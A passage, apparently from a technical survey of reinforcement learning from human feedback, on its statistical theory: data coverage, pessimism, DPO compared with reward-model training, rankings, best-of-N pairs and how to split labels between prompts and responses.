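Both bounds limit the average error on the kinds of pairs in the data. A policy is free to choose responses quite unlike those, so what it loses depends on data coverage. For a linear reward, let $v$ be the features of some reference response and let $w = \mathbb E_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))] - v$ be the average feature difference between the best policy's responses and the reference. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the error in the estimated advantage of the best policy is at most

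$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D}\cdot \Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = \|\Sigma_D^{-1/2}w\|_2 .$$

The coefficient $\Lambda$ measures data coverage, and smaller is better. It is infinite if $w$ has a component that no comparison tested.

The reference is needed because comparisons reveal only differences between responses. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second feature, so without a reference $\Lambda$ is infinite. Using the second response as the reference reduces $\Lambda$ to 1 by removing the first feature, which doesn't affect the choice between the two responses because it is the same for both.

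For a general reward class, Zhan and colleagues divide each candidate reward function's error on the target policy's advantage by its typical error on compared pairs, and define coverage as the largest such ratio. Other papers use ratios of probabilities. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) say that a base model has global coverage with constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ if no policy gives any response more than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times the probability that the base model gives it.

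That condition is extremely strong. For each response, some policy produces it with probability one, so the base model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. Because these probabilities sum to one, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ can't be smaller than the number of responses, and a bound that contains it still depends on that number. For the short paragraphs counted earlier, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{470}$.

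Song and colleagues also define local coverage, which restricts the same ratio to policies within a fixed KL divergence of the base model. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) adopts the same idea, on the grounds that the KL penalty keeps the trained policy nearby. The local constant is never larger than the global one, but it can still be very large. If a policy gives some response probability $p$ and has a divergence of $k$ from the base model, Song and colleagues' calculation allows a ratio as large as $e^{k/p}$. With $k=10$ and $p=0.5$, that is nearly 500 million. Local coverage therefore has to be assumed, because limiting the divergence does not guarantee it.

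### Four responses and one unlucky verdict

Poor coverage can ruin a policy even when the data cover the best response very well. Zhu and colleagues prove this with one prompt, four responses and the true weights $(-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$:

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ with B |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | $n-1$ with A, 1 with C |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 with B |
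| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

D is the best response, and nobody has compared it with anything. This does no harm because D differs from C in the same way that A differs from B, and $n-1$ comparisons give information about that difference. With C as the reference, the coverage coefficient for D is very close to 1.

The first weight is the problem because its estimate depends on a single verdict. B beats C with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. If that happens, the maximum likelihood estimate of the first weight is positive, although the true value is −1, and A and B appear to be the two best responses. A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward then chooses one of them and loses at least 1 in reward.

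More comparisons of A with B can't fix this. As $n$ grows, the expected suboptimality approaches about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues' theorem gives a conservative lower bound of 0.1 for every $n>1$.

Their remedy is pessimism, which scores a policy by the lowest reward still consistent with the data. The algorithm keeps every weight vector within the error bound of $\hat\theta$, and gives each policy the score

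$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top w_\pi - f_n\,\|\Sigma_D^{-1/2}w_\pi\|_2 ,$$

where $w_\pi$ is the policy's average feature difference from the reference and $f_n$ is the right-hand side of the estimation bound. It then picks the policy with the highest score. One verdict is far too little to rule out a first weight of −1, so A scores at most −0.9 and B at most −1. D's score rises towards its true value of 0.1 as $n$ grows. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of D's estimated reward is about 0.02, small enough for D to win comfortably under an ordinary 95% confidence limit. For this example, pessimism has a suboptimality of at most a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$.

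The general guarantee takes only a few lines. As long as the true weights lie in the confidence set, no policy's score exceeds its true value. The chosen policy is therefore worth at least its own score, which is at least the best policy's score. That score falls short of the best policy's true value by at most $2f_n\Lambda$. Only the coverage of the best policy enters, and large errors about bad responses cost nothing, so

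$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}} .$$

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT serves as a stand-in for pessimism. The four responses show the limits of that idea. If the base model mostly produces A and B, which would explain why the data are mostly about them, a KL penalty holds the policy to A and B, the two worst responses. Exact pessimism is also hard to run on a neural network. Zhan and colleagues' version keeps all reward functions whose likelihood is close to the maximum and optimises the policy against the least favourable one, a search that they describe as computationally hard in general. (Pessimism also has a failure of its own when a prompt has many acceptable responses, which comes up later.)

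No other method can do much better on the hardest problems with the same $d$ and $\Lambda$. For $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and $n$ at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, Zhu and colleagues prove that every algorithm has, on some problem, a suboptimality of at least

$$C\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} .$$

This matches the upper bound apart from constants and the factor $1/\gamma$, so the number of comparisons needed is proportional to $d\Lambda^2/\varepsilon^2$. It doubles when the number of features doubles and quadruples when $\Lambda$ doubles.

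The lower bound comes from a problem with $d/3$ prompts, each with three responses and its own features. For every prompt, one response is either slightly better or slightly worse than another, and only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve this uncertain response. The learner has to work out which is better separately for each prompt, as if it were filling in a table of rewards, so the bound's dependence on $d$ is a dependence on the number of prompts. A shared reward class saves comparisons only to the extent that different prompts use the same features.

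### Features that move and rewards outside the class

One of the two main assumptions behind these theorems is that the features are fixed before the first comparison is collected. But as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, InstructGPT's training also adjusted the layers that produce the features.

Their own extension to nonlinear rewards has an error term that does not shrink as the data grow. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that term. It replaces the features with the gradient of the reward with respect to the network's parameters, which measures how the reward changes with each parameter. The error then falls to zero at the usual rate of $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is now the number of trainable parameters.

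The theorem requires the comparisons to inform the learner about every direction in parameter space. Since $n$ comparisons can cover at most $n$ directions, there must be at least as many comparisons as trainable parameters. The theorem can therefore apply when developers train only the last layer or a small add-on, but not when they train all 6 billion parameters of a reward model on a million comparisons.

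The other assumption is realizability, meaning that the true reward belongs to the class. If it doesn't, the fit still converges as data are added, but to the wrong function. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting the Bradley–Terry model then finds the rewards in the class whose predicted win probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. Pairs that appear more often count for more, so a different choice of pairs can lead to a different reward function even with unlimited labels.

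They checked this on synthetic data by altering the preferences so that no set of rewards could reproduce them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting rewards the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences, but from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered preferences. The fitted rewards approached the best-fitting rewards about equally well in both cases.

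### Margin and connectivity in real data

Pukdee and colleagues also bound a simpler measure, accuracy, which is the chance that the learned reward function puts a random pair of responses in the right order. It gets the order wrong only when the error in the estimated gap is larger than the true gap, which they call the margin. Errors depend on connectivity, $\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}$. This is the smallest value, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of their average squared disagreement on the compared pairs divided by the variance of their difference on the test responses. When connectivity is low, two candidates can agree closely on the compared pairs and still disagree on the test responses. For a table, connectivity corresponds to the Laplacian eigenvalue in Shah and colleagues' bound, and for linear rewards to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

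When the class contains the true reward, with high probability the accuracy is at least

$$\max_{k>0}\left[\Pr(\text{margin}\ge k) - \frac{D\cdot\mathrm{Comp}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}}\right].$$

Here $D$ is a constant and Comp measures the complexity of the reward class relative to the sample size. The formula comes from setting a threshold $k$ and treating every pair with a smaller margin as misordered. Among the other pairs, a wrong ordering requires an error larger than $k$, and the share of such errors is at most the mean squared error divided by $k^2$. The bound covers any class of bounded rewards, including neural networks, but Comp typically falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, whereas the squared error in the linear bound falls as $1/n$.

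To test these ideas on real preferences, they trained a linear reward on the frozen features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP consists of answers from Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They always tested on UltraFeedback pairs, which a strong existing reward model had relabelled.

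| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but yields higher accuracy than both safety datasets, which fits its much higher connectivity. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and yields the highest accuracy. Contrary to the theory, PKU-SafeRLHF yields accuracy no lower than HH-RLHF does, despite having about a quarter of the connectivity and slightly smaller margins. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margins from the effect of similarity between the training and test data.

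The margins warrant some caution because they come from the learned rewards. A gap of 10 would mean a win probability of 99.995%, but human labellers agree with one another far less often. The margins probably reflect how far training pushed the scores apart as much as they reflect the preferences.

In synthetic experiments, where the true rewards were known, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

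The accuracies are higher than the linear bound suggests. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, so by the $4d/n$ rule, 10,000 comparisons leave a typical error of about 1.3 in the reward gap. This is nearly as large as the gap of 1.6 that would explain how often InstructGPT's labellers agree. An accuracy of 82% suggests that human preferences depend mainly on far fewer than 4,096 directions in feature space.

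### With or without a separate reward model

DPO learns a reward only implicitly, as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The question is whether that takes more comparisons than fitting an explicit reward model.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two-stage RLHF and DPO when the reward is linear in $d_R$ features and the logarithm of the policy is linear, up to normalisation, in $d_P$ features. Both methods fall short of the highest reward by an amount proportional to β, because the KL penalty holds the policy back. Statistical error adds a term of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO. DPO's term falls faster with $n$ but grows as β shrinks. Setting β in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ balances DPO's two sources of error and leaves a total error of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If describing a good policy takes ten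 times as many features as describing the reward, DPO then needs about ten times as many comparisons as RLHF for the same error.

When the two methods use the same features of whole responses, they have the same unknown weights and the same sample complexity in comparisons. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, first posted in May 2025, and look for a difference at the level of tokens. A reward model scores a complete response, but a policy has to choose the first token before generating the rest, so its probabilities for that token must reflect how good the response is likely to be after each choice. That depends on the base model as well as the reward, and it can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

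They prove a gap between reward learning and DPO for two-token responses, where the part of the reward that concerns the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward learner that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$ on the compared pairs, while the reward implicit in DPO has an error of at least order $d/n$ for any estimator.

At realistic sizes, the advantage is moderate. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. With 4,096 features, $k\log d$ is then between about 1,400 and 2,600, so the saving is a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.9, ignoring constants. The lower bound for DPO also applies only once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, which here is about 17 million comparisons. The estimator that achieves the fast rate generally has to search over subsets of features. Their computationally efficient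 alternative has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is worse than $d/n$ at such large $n$. The theorem therefore establishes that a gap exists, but not that reward learning benefits from it in practice.

Their experiment is more direct evidence. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, both with DPO and as an explicit reward model. When data were scarce, the explicit reward model did better at judging both which response was better and which was safer. The models were small, and each result rests on three runs.

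With unlimited comparisons, the winner depends on which model is too limited to represent its target. Shi and colleagues work through the cases, measuring a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty:

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The two methods tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, sometimes strictly better |
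| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, sometimes strictly better |
| No | No | Either can win; they tie if both can express the same rewards |

When both models fall short in the same way, an online version of DPO, which collects comparisons of the current policy's own responses, can beat both methods. Experiments that froze some of the layers to weaken one model or the other matched the predictions in the middle two rows. The third row could matter in practice because developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. But scoring a finished response is easier than writing one, so a smaller reward model isn't necessarily the weaker of the two.

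*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an extreme example of the second row. In its example with three responses, DPO ends with a lower true reward than the policy it started from, even with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation of its loss, whereas two-stage RLHF would have improved on that policy. The outcome depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and DPO avoids this failure if comparisons of the first two responses greatly outnumber the others. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also proves that RLHF's target policy minimises DPO's loss only if a further condition holds that the usual derivation leaves implicit.

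DPO also needs better coverage than two-stage RLHF. Suppose the base model gives two responses 50% each and never produces a third. The comparisons involve only the first two, and DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that keeps this ratio but gives 99% of its probability to the third response has the same loss as one that never produces it. In two-stage RLHF, the KL penalty applies to responses that the current policy generates, so moving probability to the third response would make the penalty infinite.

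Song and colleagues prove that, in general, DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. They also find that global coverage is enough for DPO. This is consistent with the three-response example because the policy class there is too narrow to express the true preferences.

Sharing features between responses can also help DPO. Developers have often noticed that DPO lowers the probability of the preferred responses along with the rejected ones. Song and colleagues show that this can be desirable when all the compared responses are mediocre, because shared features can direct the freed probability towards better responses that nobody has compared. Without shared features, that probability may go to worse responses.

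A hybrid method, HyPO, fits the comparisons as DPO does but computes the KL penalty on fresh responses from the current policy. It beat DPO on a standard summarisation task and on general chat benchmarks. HyPO requires generating extra responses but uses the same number of human comparisons.

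## Many prompts or many responses per prompt

When all prompts share one reward function, a label on one prompt helps with the others, so developers can choose how to spread their labels. With 10,000 comparisons, labellers could judge one pair of responses on each of 10,000 prompts or ten pairs on each of 1,000.

### Variation between prompts and noise within them

A simple variance calculation illustrates the choice, though it is not a theorem about RLHF. Suppose a developer wants to estimate one general fact about labellers' taste, such as how much they value brevity. That taste varies from prompt to prompt with variance $A$, and a single comparison measures it on one prompt with noise of variance $B$. With $m$ prompts (in this section, $m$ counts prompts) and $k$ pairs on each, the average has variance

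$$\frac{A}{m}+\frac{B}{mk}.$$

If $A=B=1$, one pair on each of 10,000 prompts gives 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002. Ten pairs on each of 1,000 prompts gives 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, more than five times as much. The noise term is the same in both cases because it depends only on the total number of labels. The other term depends only on the number of prompts, so if prompts are free, one pair per prompt is the best split, whatever $A$ and $B$ are.

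The answer changes when prompts cost money. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and a label costs $c_l$, the variance for a fixed budget is smallest at

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_l}\cdot\frac{B}{A}}.$$

If experts write prompts for 9 dollars each, labels cost 1 dollar each and $A=B=1$, the best choice is three pairs per prompt. A budget of 10,000 dollars then buys 833 prompts and gives a variance of 0.0016, compared with 0.0020 for one pair per prompt and 0.0021 for ten. The choice matters much less than when prompts are free. Noisy labels, or prompts that hardly differ from one another, also raise $k^*$. If only 1,000 prompts exist, going from one pair per prompt to ten lowers the variance from 0.002 to 0.0011, but further labels can't lower it below 0.001.

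Public datasets of human preferences tend to have many prompts and few response pairs per prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) pairs responses to the same prompt from two different models and has three to five people judge each pair. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses in some of its experiments, has 10,461 pairs on 5,323 prompts, with four judgements of each pair. Repeating a judgement reduces only the labellers' noise, so by the variance formula it is the least productive use of a label, though it does show which pairs people disagree about. *ResponseRank* keeps one of the four judgements at random for its training set, to imitate typical RLHF data.

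### What a ranking adds

A ranking of $K$ responses is another way to get more out of each prompt. The standard model for rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeller picks the best response with probability proportional to $e^{r^*}$, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_j)}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K}e^{r^*(x,y_l)}}.$$

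With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the labeller picks the highest-reward response first with probability 67% and then orders the other two correctly with probability 73%, so the whole ranking is right 49% of the time.

There are two ways to fit a reward function to rankings. The full-ranking estimator maximises the probability above. The other method, which InstructGPT's developers used, splits each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. Under the Plackett–Luce model, each pair follows the Bradley–Terry model, but pairs from the same ranking are not independent.

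Zhu and colleagues bound the error of both methods for linear rewards, where $n$ is now the number of rankings. For splitting, the bound has the same form as for single comparisons and does not contain $K$. For the full-ranking estimator, the term $d+\log(1/\delta)$ is multiplied by $K^4$. Taken literally, that means 6,561 times as many rankings when $K=9$, which is hard to believe because a ranking gives more information than a single comparison. They attribute the factor to a loose proof, and they treat $K$ as a small constant because people struggle to rank more than about seven items. They also show that the full-ranking estimator is the more efficient of the two as $n$ grows.

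That advantage can be calculated for responses of equal quality. Picking the best of $s$ such responses gives $1-1/s$ units of statistical information about their rewards, so a single comparison gives half a unit. A ranking of $K$ responses is a series of such picks, and together they give as much information as $2(K-H_K)$ independent comparisons, where $H_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$. With splitting, the number is $3K(K-1)/(2K+2)$.

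| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in comparisons, full ranking | Worth in comparisons, split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses little information, about 6% with four responses and 12% with nine. But a ranking of nine is worth only about 12 comparisons, far fewer than the 36 pairs it contains, and they all concern one prompt. In the variance formula with $A=B=1$, a ranking of nine is worth less than two pairs on different prompts, although the labeller must read nine responses instead of four. If prompts differ much less ($A=0.1$), the ranking is worth about six such pairs.

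A ranking should therefore help more as $K$ grows, yet earlier bounds for learning from rankings get worse with $K$. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove the first bound that improves. In their setting, prompts arrive one at a time and the algorithm chooses up to $K$ responses for the labeller to rank. After $T$ rankings of $K$ responses each, the suboptimality of their splitting version is at most of order

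$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}+\frac{e^{6B}d^2}{T},$$

up to logarithms, where $B\ge1$ now bounds the length of the reward's weight vector. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $d/(K\sqrt T)$. Judged by the first term, the number of rankings needed falls at least in proportion to $K$ and at most in proportion to $K^2$. The information calculation, in which a ranking's worth grows roughly in proportion to $K$, favours the smaller saving.

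The second term shrinks faster but starts out much larger. With $B=1$, $K=3$ and the 2,048 features used in Lee and colleagues' experiments, it remains larger until about two trillion rankings, ignoring constants. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for realistic amounts of data. They used 5,000 prompts from each of two public datasets, with an existing reward model in place of the labeller. Over 20,000 rankings, suboptimality was lower the more responses each ranking contained, up to seven. On a small synthetic problem, splitting performed better than the full-ranking version. Lee and colleagues attribute this to approximations in how the full version chooses responses.

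These results count a ranking of seven as one unit, the same as a single comparison, so they don't show that rankings save human work. How much the learner gains also depends on whether people rank the options or only pick the best one. On two simulated control tasks, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that ranking three options taught the learner as much as picking the best of five. By the calculation above, the ranking is worth 2.3 comparisons and the single pick 1.6. *Beyond Pairwise*, by Tang and Feng, generalises DPO to multiway choices and partial rankings, so language models can learn from both kinds of answer without a separate reward model.

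### Pairs built from the best of N

Many developers generate several responses per prompt but keep only one pair. They draw $N$ candidates, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either a random rejected candidate or the worst one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a reward model learns from such pairs, assuming the judge never makes a mistake.

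The mathematics is simplest when the rejected response is a fresh draw from the base model. Let $F(x,y)$ be the share of the base model's responses to $x$ that are no better than $y$. If no single response has much probability, then selecting the best of $N$ multiplies the probability of $y$ by about $N F(x,y)^{N-1}$. The reward that best fits the pairs is the logarithm of that factor, which up to a constant is

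$$r(x,y) = (N-1)\log F(x,y).$$

This puts the responses in the right order, but the gaps between their scores no longer measure how strongly anyone prefers one to another. A response better than 90% of the base model's output scores 1.8 above the median response when $N=4$ and 8.8 above it when $N=16$, whether their true rewards differ by 0.1 or by 10. When the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy for this reward is exactly the distribution of the best of $N$ draws from the base model, so raising $N$ without raising $\beta$ moves the policy further from the base model.

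When both responses come from the same pool of candidates, the chosen one is always truly better. Widening the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses therefore always improves the fit, so an unrestricted reward function would grow without limit. For bounded reward classes, Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the rejected response is random, the fitted reward approaches the reward for the fresh-draw case as $N$ grows. If the rejected response is the worst candidate, the fitted reward approaches a similar target that also preserves the order.

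Raising $N$ has opposite effects on the two quantities in their earlier accuracy bound. Margins grow in proportion to $N$, but connectivity falls because the same few excellent responses keep winning. The comparison graph approaches a star centred on the best response if the rejected response is chosen at random, and a single edge if it is always the worst candidate. A star was nearly as good as a complete graph in the tabular setting, where the outer responses sometimes won. Here the centre almost always wins, so the labels give little information about which outer response is better. The error term in the bound is proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}})$, so raising $N$ helps until connectivity falls faster than $N^2$ rises.

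On synthetic data, the best $N$ did shrink as the number of pairs grew. From 8,192 pairs upwards, $N=2$ matched or beat every larger value, and with 131,072 pairs it beat $N=8$ by up to 10%. A more realistic test used responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, as the judge. Larger $N$ again helped when pairs were few: 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. With many pairs, small $N$ matched larger $N$ but never beat it.

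Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce, and a small $N$ with more pairs when labels are plentiful, as with AI judges. But a large $N$ saves human work only when a person can pick the best candidate at a glance, as in their example of images. They estimate that finding the best of $N$ takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which has $N-1$ matches. Finding the best of 16 for 2,048 prompts takes 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with $N=2$. It also takes twice as many generated responses.

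Their third recommendation is to choose the source of candidates to suit the final use. The margin between two responses grows with the share of candidates whose quality lies between them. A safety dataset, for example, should include many mediocre responses, which separate the harmful from the acceptable. They tested this with $N=4$ by making responses in some bands of quality more or less common. On safety prompts, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy and adding high-scoring ones lowered it, as predicted. For school mathematics, they advise including many nearly correct solutions, yet accuracy rose when they removed medium-scoring responses. They explain that the model's solutions were already so good that the medium band was too high to separate right answers from plausible wrong ones. That may be so, but the result shows that the principle is hard to apply without knowing the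 scores in advance.

### Errors from prompts, generated responses and labels

Developers face a similar choice when they train the policy, except that the extra responses need no human labels. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between a policy's score on a training sample and its true value on all prompts, with the KL penalty included in both. With rewards between 0 and 1, $m$ prompts and $k$ generated responses to each, the difference is at most

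$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2mk}}\right)+\mathcal C\sqrt{L}+\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big]$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the quantity that the KL penalty averages. To keep training stable, developers often clip it to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, and the last term is the resulting bias. $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it learned from, and $\mathcal C$ measures how far the policy has moved from those data.

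The two square roots have the same structure as the variance formula. InstructGPT's developers generated 256,000 responses to 31,000 prompts, about eight each. With $\delta=5\%$, the square roots are 0.0084 for prompts and 0.0029 for responses, which add up to 0.011. One response to each of 256,000 prompts would have given 0.006. If every response takes the same amount of computing, one response per prompt ($k=1$) is always best. If processing a new prompt takes $c_p$ units of computing and generating a response takes $c_r$, the bound is smallest when $k$ is $(c_p/c_r)^{2/3}$ or 1, whichever is larger. A sharper analysis based on variances gives the earlier square-root rule. Reading a prompt usually takes less computing than writing a response, so under both rules a single response is mostly best unless responses vary far more within a prompt than between prompts.

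Yet developers commonly generate several responses per prompt. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model with 1 to 16 responses per prompt and got most of the gain with 4. With their 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average over five benchmarks rose from 50.7 before RLHF to 53.5 with 4 responses and 53.6 with 16. This does not contradict the bound, which describes how well a sample represents the objective. A training step also needs a useful contrast between good and bad responses, and they scored each response relative to the others for the same prompt, which requires at least two. Their batches also grew with the number of responses, so the runs with 16 used four times as many responses as the runs with 4.

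The term that depends on human labels, $\mathcal C\sqrt L$, can easily be the largest. Suppose the policy now produces only responses of a kind that made up 1% of the reward model's data. Then $\mathcal C$ is at least 10, and a typical reward error of 0.05 allows a discrepancy of 0.5, half the reward range. More prompts or generated responses don't reduce this term. New comparisons can reduce $L$, and if they involve responses like the current policy's, they can also reduce $\mathcal C$. For a linear reward, $\sqrt L$ should halve when the number of comparisons quadruples, but Tang and colleagues derive no rule for how many to collect. As a rough guide, the bound suggests that the budget should go first to enough prompts to make the sampling error small, then to labels on the policy's recent output.

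The figure of 0.011 applies to a policy fixed before the sample is drawn. Using the sample to choose among 100 saved versions of the policy makes the square roots about 50% larger. For a policy trained on the sample, the bound replaces $\log(4/\delta)$ with a measure of how much training has changed the parameters. For a large network, this measure could exceed the number of prompts and make the bound uninformative.

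Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, also find an error of order $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of prompts, but theirs does not depend explicitly on the number of features. Instead, they make the strong assumption that the part of any response's features that the training prompts fail to cover shrinks at least as fast as $1/m$. They also assume the true reward is known, so their theorem concerns how many prompts to use in policy training, not how many comparisons to collect.

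### Measured returns on more data

Early measurements found steady but slow gains from more comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that the accuracy of its reward models rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size, so each doubling added about the same amount. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites an estimate of 1.1% per doubling for one dataset, which means that ten times as many comparisons would add less than 4%. In its own tests on four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples, reward models trained on the best dataset gained 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling, and larger models gained less. On RewardBench, a broader benchmark that includes unfamiliar kinds of task, more data did not always improve scores and sometimes lowered them, which fits the theory's emphasis on coverage.

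Hou and colleagues ran the most direct test of the split between prompts and responses. They trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and measured how well each model picked out correct answers from several attempts. When datasets were the same size, those with more questions consistently did better, as the variance formula predicts. For example, five solutions to every question and 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions both give 55,000 examples, but the first dataset has more questions. Performance also rose almost linearly with the number of questions. However, the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so they were much less noisy than human preferences. Noisier labels would probably reduce the benefit of spreading labels over more prompts.

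More prompts did not help policy training in the same way. With over 200,000 prompts available, results on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly and then levelled off, while the score from the reward model kept rising. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model are the cause, which would correspond to the term $\mathcal C\sqrt L$ in the bound. They advise collecting as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good ones for the policy.

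More recent work focuses on the quality of pairs rather than their number. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small initial set brought almost no improvement, whereas adding curated pairs brought steady gains. It estimates that an annotated pair costs 10 to 70 cents, less than the dollar or more that Lambert quotes. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) likewise finds that, when the labelling budget is small, choosing which responses to compare works better than selecting them by fixed rules.

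Responses to a single prompt can also become less varied during training. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observed that the entropy of a model's responses, a measure of their diversity, fell continuously during RLHF. Comparing two nearly identical responses provides little information about the reward, so extra responses from the same policy are likely to be less informative late in training than at the start. Drawing the two responses from different models, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, is one way to keep them different.

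## States and multi-step decisions

So far, a response has counted as a single choice. Robots, game players and software agents make a series of choices, each of which changes the situation, or state, for the next. A language model also writes its response one token at a time. Most reinforcement learning theory concerns such sequences, and its bounds often depend on the number of states.

### One choice or many

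The standard model of multi-step decisions is a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The next state is random, with probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that depend only on the current state and action. The episode ends after $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. The sequence $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$ is a trajectory. Its reward is usually the sum of the rewards at each step, and ε now refers to this total.

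Text generation fits this description if the whole response is one action, so $H=1$, or if each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. For example, with a vocabulary of ten tokens and responses of three tokens, each prompt has one state before the first token, ten after it and 100 after the second, for a total of 111 states in which the model still has a choice. Each state offers ten actions, so a table of step rewards has 1,110 entries, while a table with one reward for each possible response has 1,000. Splitting the response into tokens doesn't make the table smaller here because only one sequence of tokens leads to each state.

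Using states saves work when different histories lead to the same state. If the quality of a text depended only on each token and the one before it, the state could consist of the position and the last token. The small case would then have 21 states and 210 state-action pairs. The table gives the number of state-action pairs for one prompt.

| What the state contains | 3 tokens, vocabulary of 10 | 100 tokens, vocabulary of 50,000 |
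|---|---|---|
| The prompt, with the whole response as one action | 1,000 | about 10^470 |
| The prompt and all the text so far | 1,110 | about 10^470 |
| The position and the last token | 210 | about 2.5 × 10^11 |

A chess position or a robot's posture summarises most of what matters about the past, but a pair of neighbouring tokens leaves out too much of the earlier text for anyone to judge the prose by it.

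### Asking only when plausible rewards disagree

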